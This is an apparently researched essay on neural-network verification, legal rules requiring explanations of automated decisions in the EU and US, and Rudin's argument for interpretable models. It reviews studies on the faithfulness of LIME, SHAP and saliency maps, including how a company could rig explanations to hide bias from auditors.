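The standard network appears more robust, but a faster verifier might reverse the comparison without any change to the networks. If every unfinished property of the wide network were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, higher than the 72.62% that the standard network could reach.

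### A steady count of papers

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for research on formal methods and safe machine learning published from 2020 to June 2025. Of 916 search results, they kept 46. They found that yearly output had remained steady, with the fewest papers in 2020 and the most in 2023. They also noted that a significant number came from 2025, although the search covered only half of that year.

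This is evidence against rapid growth in the part of the field studied, but 46 papers over five and a half years is only about eight a year. At a constant rate, chance alone could easily produce five papers in one year and eleven in another. Growth of 10% a year would raise the number from eight to about thirteen over five years, which would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

The review also covers a narrow part of the research. To match the full search string, a paper had to contain terms for five things: machine learning, formal methods, testing or traditional verification, safety or quality, and safety-critical systems. A mathematical paper on faster bounds for image classifiers, for example, might not match because it contains no terms for safety-critical systems.

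Newcomb and Ochoa then removed papers that did not explicitly mention "formal verification" or "formal methods". They also excluded work on cybersecurity, papers without empirical research, and "grey literature", meaning work published outside the usual academic channels. Finally, they excluded papers that verified controllers or code produced by a machine-learning model without applying formal methods to the model itself.

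The choice of libraries matters at least as much. The review searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect and Springer. Many of the papers behind α,β-CROWN appeared at NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations, two machine-learning conferences that publish their papers elsewhere, so the search could have missed much of the research that made verifiers faster.

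The 916 results also don't measure the size of the field. Springer alone returned 705 before Newcomb and Ochoa required certain words in the title, which reduced the number to 135. Without that requirement, the total would have been 1,486. ScienceDirect accepted only short queries, so they ran two simpler searches there.

The review is more informative about where applied research appears. Its conference papers came from 26 conferences, and no journal contributed more than one article. This fits a field spread across several disciplines, in which someone who follows only one conference would miss most of the work. The United States, Germany and China produced the most papers. To measure overall growth fairly, a review would have to cover the machine-learning conferences, search for terms such as "certified robustness", and count all years the same way.

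### Public money, standards and industry

The contest's organisers acknowledge support from US Air Force research bodies, the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation. They also name the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which concerns systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. The organisers list the same US grants in 2025 and 2026 without giving amounts, which is evidence of continuing public support but doesn't establish whether funding has grown.

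The contest runs on modest resources. MathWorks and the French public research institute CEA-List paid for its computing in 2025, and MathWorks and the company SafeIntelligence paid in 2026. Ladner and colleagues say that running every tool on rented machines is expensive. They released the evaluation software so that teams could test their tools on their own servers first.

Standards bodies have also taken up the subject. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It follows a 2021 technical report that surveys statistical and empirical methods as well as formal ones. A shared procedure makes it easier for a customer to ask a supplier for a proof. However, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so its publication doesn't show how many companies use it.

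Engineers who have never written a verifier can now run one through commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows users of a 2026 release how to prove the contest's ACAS Xu properties, as one step in a longer example that ends with deployment. However, a supplier's worked example is not evidence that customers rely on these methods.

Collins Aerospace has a more direct interest in verification because it wants to use neural networks in aircraft and needs approval for them. In 2023, the company and the European aviation regulator published a report on formal methods. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems in the company's component-wear benchmark.

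Companies have been less active in building the tools. Ten of the eleven teams in the 2026 contest came from universities or public research institutes, and the other was a single unaffiliated developer. One member of the PyRAT team worked for a software company, OCamlPro. Industry has supplied problems, money and some software, but the contest provides no example of a product in service whose safety depends on one of these proofs.

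## What laws and regulators ask to be explained

The main European and American rules require explanations, for readers ranging from refused borrowers to air accident investigators, but leave the choice of model to the company. None of them requires interpretable models wherever a model's output affects someone's life, although this is often claimed. But several require the explanation to be true and make no exception for complicated models, so a company that can't explain its model is taking a legal risk.

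### Credit scores under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Companies may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If they rely on a contract or the person's agreement, they must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result.

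Article 15 supports those rights by letting anyone ask a company whether it makes such decisions about them and, if it does, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. For years it was unclear how much information this meant, and which company had to provide it when one calculated a score and another acted on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, dealt with the second problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay, and lenders use the figure. SCHUFA could say that the lender had made the decision, and the lender didn't have the method behind the score, so an applicant might have got an explanation from neither. The court ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when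 lenders rely heavily on its score, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The duties in Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender.

The test is whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment didn't settle how much the agency has to reveal. An Austrian case brought that question to the court.

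### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her, and lost in October 2019.

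What it had told her was of little use. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which could not explain why anyone would refuse her a €10 contract. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged this before the Vienna administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed:

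- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Vienna court feared that without such a check, companies could give false information and make the right of access worthless. But the formula might be a trade secret, and the list might expose other people's data, so the court asked the CJEU for guidance.

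In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. Lawyers had disputed this because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a company can't refuse to give one because the calculation is complex.

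Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because the recipient couldn't be expected to follow either. The court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that her score would have passed the operator's minimum if she had the same record but had lived at her address five years longer.

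The agency could find this out by changing one input and running the model again. This works as well for a neural network with millions of weights as for a short table of points, so the judgment doesn't oblige anyone to use an interpretable model. Using an interpretable model wouldn't be enough to comply either. A company that sent a refused customer its complete scoring table might still have failed to give a concise explanation of her result, even if each line was simple.

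The suggestion leaves companies a lot of discretion, because many different changes might have reversed a refusal and the court didn't specify which of them the company must report. If either a longer stay at one address or a different postcode would have been enough, the agency might prefer to mention the longer stay. CK also can't run the model herself, so she can't test the agency's statement.

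The CJEU dealt with only part of the Vienna court's concern. CK has a separate right to see her personal data, including the credit profile that the operator received. The agency must also explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it sent her. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores.

A company can no longer refuse outright to give an explanation by citing trade secrecy. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state can't fix the outcome in advance when EU law requires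 case-by-case decisions.

An official might therefore see a formula hidden from the customer and could compare the company's explanation with it. That is a stronger check than CK could make alone, but it requires technical skill, and the Vienna court needed an outside expert just to decide what to ask for.

According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court, not the CJEU, must decide the dispute. It has to follow the CJEU's interpretation, which also binds other national courts with similar cases.

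### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's strongest protections apply to decisions made entirely by computer. If a bank employee seriously weighs a score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

Article 13 of the Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help to explain an output. They are meant for trained staff at a bank or an employer, who can work with error rates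 and technical terms that would mean little to a loan or job applicant.

Article 86 gives the applicant their own right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, even if an employee made the final choice. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

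Neither article requires interpretable models. A developer could satisfy Article 13 with an opaque model, good instructions and a reliable explanation tool. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but does not require mathematical proof that they are.

Most of this is not yet in force. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so it is debatable whether anyone can use it sooner.

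### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. An applicant who is refused is entitled to the specific reasons, whether a computer or a person made the decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the purpose of these requirements as making lending decisions transparent and protecting applicants against discrimination.

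The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered. In effect, the law requires a faithful explanation, though it doesn't use the term. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, applies this requirement in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. If an application fails an automated score, the reasons must come from the factors in that score. If it passes the score but an employee then rejects it, they must come from the employee's review.

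A lender can't choose vaguer or more convenient reasons. The regulation's guidance on sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, says ticking the closest reason on a standard list is not enough. For example, a lender that checks only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

But the explanation can be very short, because the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's stay was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An American notice can comply while giving much less than the CJEU expects, since the lender doesn't have to tell the applicant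 what would have changed the result.

It can also be hard to say which reasons were the principal ones, even with a simple points table. The commentary accepts two methods, among others. The lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 70:

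| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 100 | 112 |

Her largest gap was 15 points on length of residence when compared with people who just passed, and 20 points on payment history when compared with all applicants. If the lender reported only the largest gap, the reason it gave her would depend on which comparison it used. Both reasons come from the same fully readable model, so making a model interpretable doesn't determine which of its workings count as the reason for a decision.

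A neural network is harder to explain because it has no separate points for each factor. The effect of a short stay at one address may depend on income, age of debts and everything else in the application, so the lender needs a post hoc method to estimate which factors mattered. Under the commentary, the lender may use any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two above, but both start from points per factor, so it's unclear what a similar result would be for a network. Critics of opaque models have also forcefully raised the scientific question of whether post hoc methods are accurate enough at all.

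### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Adverse Action Notification Requirements in Connection with Credit Decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022) addresses lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to accurately identify the reasons for their decisions. According to JD Supra's summary, *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022), the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, and not understanding its own system is no defence. A lender breaks the law if it uses an algorithm that prevents it from giving the required reasons.

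This circular came closest of all the American documents on credit decisions to demanding interpretable models, but it still allowed an opaque model if the lender could get accurate reasons out of it. A second circular followed in September 2023. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), it warned that lenders with complex models often can't rely on the checklist in the sample forms.

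The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau's general reason was a new policy of not issuing guidance, and that it didn't dispute the content of any of the documents.

The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, not from the circulars. The commentary on the regulation has no exception for models that their owners can't understand. A court could reach the same conclusion as Circular 2022-03 without citing it. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the federal regulator would treat them.

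*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), an opinion column in a mortgage trade magazine, reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026 with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. The numbers and content are so similar that Liput may have confused the two, and a lender shouldn't rely on the column without the official text.

The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists three main subjects of the amendment, and refusal notices are not among them. One change still affects what an applicant can do with a notice. The amended regulation states that ECOA does not authorise claims of disparate impact, meaning claims that a policy disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. If an applicant learned from a notice that length of residence counted against her, and could show that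 this factor disadvantages one ethnic group most, that alone would not support a claim under ECOA.

### How banks are expected to check their models

A bank needs to know whether its models work, apart from what it tells applicants. In April 2026, three US banking regulators, including the Federal Reserve, replaced their main 2011 guidance on this subject with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Its central idea is "effective challenge", a critical review by experts who know enough to find problems, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing to get them fixed.

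Reviewers normally examine a model before its first use. They look at its design and assumptions, then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. For some models, they can assess the theory behind the design. For others, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. So a bank could keep an opaque model, test it against a simpler one, and investigate the cases where the two disagree.

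The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, which gives banks some reason to prefer simple models. It also covers cases where a bank buys a model without receiving the code, data or method behind it. The bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its results with actual outcomes. An interpretable model would make this review easier, but the guidance doesn't call for one.

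The regulators also could not easily use this guidance to enforce such a demand. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors do not criticize banks for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, writes in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these systems. The same bulletin cancels the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

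### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical products, including software that uses machine learning, may go on sale. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning medical devices. The principles encourage manufacturers to tell doctors, patients and others what a device is for, how it was developed, how well it performs and, "when available", its logic.

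Those two words allow for devices whose logic nobody can explain. If a network finds tumours reliably in well-designed trials, the manufacturer can report which patients took part, how often the network was wrong and which patients it works less well for. These facts may be more useful to a doctor than an account of the network's calculations. The pneumonia study is a reason to want the logic too, because a readable rule revealed the danger to patients with asthma.

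US law also gives developers an incentive to show a model's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to doctors is not a medical device, so it avoids the FDA's device rules. One condition is that the doctor must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, however clear its explanations are. The Act doesn't require an interpretable model, but the review condition would be much easier to meet with a short list of readable rules than with a deep network.

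### Aviation asks for correctness and explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both evidence that a model works and the information that people need about it. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second edition came out in 2024, treats the two separately. The paper is guidance for companies that want approval, and it covers systems that assist people such as pilots and air traffic controllers or work alongside them.

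EASA calls the first part "learning assurance". Engineers can't trace requirements to trained weights as they can to lines of code, so the company has to show that its data suit the task, that it controlled the training process, and that the finished model performs well on new inputs and stays stable when inputs change slightly. Formal verification can supply some of this evidence.

The other part is explainability. EASA wants people to receive understandable and reliable information about how a system produces its results, in the right detail and at the right time. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information, including records from the flight, to find out why a system behaved as it did, while pilots need far less but need it immediately.

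Neither part can replace the other. A pilot can't learn from a proof about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks which aircraft caused the advice she has just received. A display could show her the intruder's position and expected path, but even a clear display wouldn't be evidence that the network gives the correct advice in every other encounter.

The display also doesn't have to show anything about the network's weights. EASA can therefore ask for explainability without requiring an interpretable model, although such a model would make it easier for investigators to reconstruct a wrong decision. In November 2025 the agency published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its approach into detailed specifications and guidance, partly in response to the AI Act.

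### Three purposes behind the demand

The rules differ partly because explanations serve different purposes. The table shows the main purpose of explanations under each rule and the rule's legal force in October 2026.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Main purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | company making the automated decision, to the person concerned | contesting a decision | binding |
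| AI Act, Article 86 | organisation using the system, to the person affected | contesting a decision | linked to the postponed high-risk rules |
| ECOA and Regulation B | lender, to the refused applicant | contesting a decision | binding |
| AI Act, Article 13 | developer, to the organisation using the system | overseeing a system | from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US guidance on bank models | model developers, to the bank's reviewers | overseeing a system | not binding |
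| FDA transparency principles | manufacturer, to doctors, patients and others | overseeing a system | not binding |
| EASA concept paper | manufacturer, to the regulator, investigators and pilots | approving a product | guidance, with a rule proposal |

Someone contesting a decision needs a short account of her case, in ordinary language, that she can compare with the facts. If a lender cites her payment history and she has never missed a payment, she has found an error. That account is almost useless to a bank's reviewers, who want to know how the model treats thousands of applicants and when it starts to fail. A regulator approving an aircraft system needs evidence about situations that haven't happened yet, and no explanation of past decisions can supply it.

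Formal proofs can supply some of that evidence, and they could occasionally help with a contested decision. If an applicant suspects that her sex affected a refusal, a proof that changing her recorded sex never alters the model's decision would address her suspicion more completely than a list of reasons. However, other data could still act as a proxy for her sex, and none of these rules requires such a proof.

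No rule in the table requires an interpretable model, so the common claim that the law requires one is wrong. The case for one is stronger as practical advice, especially for lenders. European law requires an account of the procedure actually applied, and American law requires the factors actually considered. A lender that uses a short points table to score applicants can read both from it. A lender that uses a neural network needs a second program to work them out, and if that program gets them wrong, the lender has broken the law even if it believed what it told the applicant.

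## The case for using only interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals, courts and lenders shouldn't rely on a separate program to explain their models' decisions, because they can use models that people are able to read directly. The essay, which appeared in a journal in 2019, makes an argument with three premises:

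1. Post hoc explanations are not fully faithful to the models they describe.
2. Unfaithful explanations do harm when a decision seriously affects someone's life.
3. An interpretable model can usually match an opaque one in accuracy.
4. Therefore, people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks may need an opaque model, but she had not found such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. The argument also assumes that people who can understand a model will notice its faults and make better decisions with it.

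### How faithful post hoc explanations are

Rudin's logical argument for the first premise is that if an explanation agreed with the model on every input, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether her case is one of them.

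This argument works against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but a refused borrower is asking about one decision. The statement "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of an opaque model, and running the model again with the lower debt would confirm it. Rudin replies that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person and may depend on facts outside the database. These are fair objections to the usefulness of such statements, but they don't show that the statements are unfaithful to the model.

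The first premise therefore depends on how well the common methods perform. LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular for data in tables. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP replaces many different combinations of features with values from typical cases. It then uses a rule from game theory to assign each feature a share of the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

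SHAP's figures are easy to misread. Suppose a credit model uses only the applicant's debt. An applicant who owes $5,000 scores 70, and the average score is 50. SHAP's contributions have to add up to the difference, so debt gets +20 whether paying off $1,000 would raise her score to 75 or lower it to 60.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method that treats features separately when they don't interact and whose contributions add up in this way. If the class of possible models is as varied as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only these contributions can't be sure of doing better than random guessing about whether raising a feature would raise the output. A contribution of zero also doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature.

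The theorem covers the worst case, and someone who knows more about the model, for example that it is linear, can do better. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found such failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with changed inputs. For the applicant above, a single run with a debt of $4,000 would be enough. The theorem therefore counts against the popular tools, but the recommended method gets true answers from an opaque model.

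### Explanations that someone has rigged

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP create don't resemble real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest company could exploit this. They built classifiers that decided by race or sex alone, then added a detector that guessed whether an input was a real case or an altered copy. The system applied the biased rule to inputs the detector judged real and a harmless rule, based on an unrelated feature, to the rest.

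On three datasets about reoffending, violent crime and credit, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in 91% to 100% of test cases. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless feature as a decoy, it failed to rank race or sex first in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two decoys that share fell to about 70%. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also didn't follow the biased rule on 9% to 25% of real cases, so the company would have had to give up some of the discrimination it wanted to hide.

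*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) offers auditors a defence against this attack. The auditor independently collects real cases and compares the model's output for each altered input with its outputs for similar real ones. A mismatch suggests that the model treats altered inputs differently. On real-world datasets, this method detected the attack and revealed the hidden features the classifier was using. A more sophisticated attack might still go undetected.

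These experiments matter most to a regulator that doesn't trust the company it is examining. They are weak evidence about an honest lender, whose model contains no detector. But Rudin's alternative has an advantage for such a regulator, because a company can't hide a rule about race in a short list it has to publish.

### Pictures that don't depend on the model

A common way to explain an image model's prediction is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that influenced it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. This removes what the network learned in training, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned.

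Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps throughout, while the plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Even a simple edge detector, which uses no network, made pictures that looked much like some of the maps, so a map's convincing appearance is not evidence that it is faithful to the network.

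Later work has made these tests look less decisive. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) treats passing the random-weights test as necessary for a correct explanation, but not sufficient. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) doubt that even failing it is conclusive. They show that maps of pure noise score extremely well, because each one differs from the last. They also show that a network with some random layers can still behave much as it did before, in which case a faithful map should also stay partly the same. When they blurred the highlighted regions and measured how far the prediction changed, Guided Backpropagation did better than several of the methods that pass the random-weights test.

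The measures of faithfulness also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two common ones. Sufficiency measures whether the model would give the same output from only the features named in the explanation, and comprehensiveness measures how far the output changes without them. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with missed payments and also anyone with too much debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only her missed payments gets the best possible score for sufficiency, because they are enough for a refusal, but zero for comprehensiveness, because without them the model would still refuse her for her debt.

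Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that these have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send, and find that a notice's purpose and form justify some of the choices in one bank's proposed method but leave others unresolved. Even with a readable model, the lender would have to decide whether a short notice should mention one rule or both, much as it does with a points table.

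The first premise is therefore true of popular methods when people treat their output as a general account of the model, but it is false if it means that nobody can say anything exactly true about an opaque model's decision.

### Who has suffered from a wrong explanation

Rudin's main example for the second premise is COMPAS, a commercial score that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, so the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Race had an effect in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that ProPublica may have been wrong, because COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race. Race could therefore improve the linear model's fit even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Whether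 COMPAS makes more errors about one group than another is a separate question, which doesn't depend on the linear model.

Her other examples concern complicated or secret models more than wrong explanations. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that needs three answers. During the California wildfires of 2018, a company's secret model rated dangerous air as good. Nobody had relied on a post hoc explanation, though, and it isn't known whether an interpretable model would have done better.

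COMPAS is also a poor example of a model that nobody could understand. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. A court could end that secrecy by requiring disclosure, without requiring a new kind of model.

An imperfect explanation can even prevent harm. Zech and colleagues found that a network for reading chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Rudin herself writes that an explanation tool would have revealed this. The tool would only have to highlight the word in some of the images for a developer to find the fault. But a borrower who is refused a loan has just one decision to ask about, and a method that is right nine times out of ten may mislead her. So the second premise is stronger for explanations that people receive about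 their own cases than for those that engineers use to find bugs.

### Short rule lists against COMPAS

Rudin's evidence for the third premise includes a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS produced it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
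3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates. Because the list is readable, anyone can see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record, and a defence lawyer can argue about whether that is acceptable.

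CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets the penalty for each added rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects more than 1% of the training cases, or more than 100 people out of 10,000. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts that let it find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. A related program, RiskSLIM, builds tables of points using cutting planes, the same kind of extra constraint that speeds up neural-network verifiers. In one of its tables, a 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets two points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years.

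Dressel and Farid reported in 2018, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, that a linear model using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. Both were right only about two-thirds of the time, which may mainly show that no method can predict future arrests well from these data. Matching COMPAS is also a weak test of the third premise, because COMPAS isn't a product of modern machine learning. Rudin's stronger evidence is that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending no better than interpretable ones do, across several definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

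She gives two examples from other fields. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well on the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The researchers improved performance more by reading their results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Even if an opaque model had performed best on the original data, an interpretable one might have performed better in the end because it helped the researchers improve the data.

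### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set for a dataset is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. Because data are limited, this set may be large. With 1,000 test cases, for example, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, and very different models can fall within that margin. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read.

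Rudin acknowledges that this is a conjecture. Her reason for it is that different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. But a large set of similarly good models could still consist entirely of complicated ones, and a simple one may be hard to find even if it exists.

The same idea creates a difficulty for interpretable models. Many of the most accurate ones are additive, which means that they give each feature its own contribution and add these up:

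f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

A reader can plot each term of an additive model as a curve, or as a heat map if it combines two features. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that several additive models can predict about equally well yet show noticeably different patterns. One model might show risk rising steadily with age, while another equally accurate model shows a jump at 65. Each curve shows exactly how its model calculates risk, but that doesn't mean risk varies that way among patients. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, though they may also choose the one that agrees with their prejudices.

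### What recent benchmarks add

The opaque models that compete with interpretable ones have changed since Rudin wrote in 2018. For data in tables, the usual opaque model was a set of boosted trees, in which hundreds of small decision trees correct one another's errors. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that combining trees this way greatly improves on a single tree but makes the result harder to interpret. Tabular foundation models, which are newer, are trained in advance on a huge number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without ordinary training.

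*TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, ranked tuned neural networks and boosted trees above the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL. By late 2026, foundation models held the top places among 99 methods on the benchmark's 51 datasets, according to *TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model. For high-stakes decisions, the size of the performance gap between models matters more than how often one beats another, which is what this kind of ranking shows.

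*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an average gap across 49 classification datasets, and *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives results for individual medical datasets. The table compares XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, with versions of the foundation model TabPFN. Higher scores are better, but scores can't be compared across rows.

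| Data | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 49 datasets | 0.828 | 0.854 |
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Intensive care, MIMIC records | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| Intensive care, eICU records | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The foundation model outperforms boosted trees on average, so an additive model that only matches boosted trees might now perform slightly worse than the best opaque model. But boosted trees do better on both sets of intensive-care records, where the stakes are highest.

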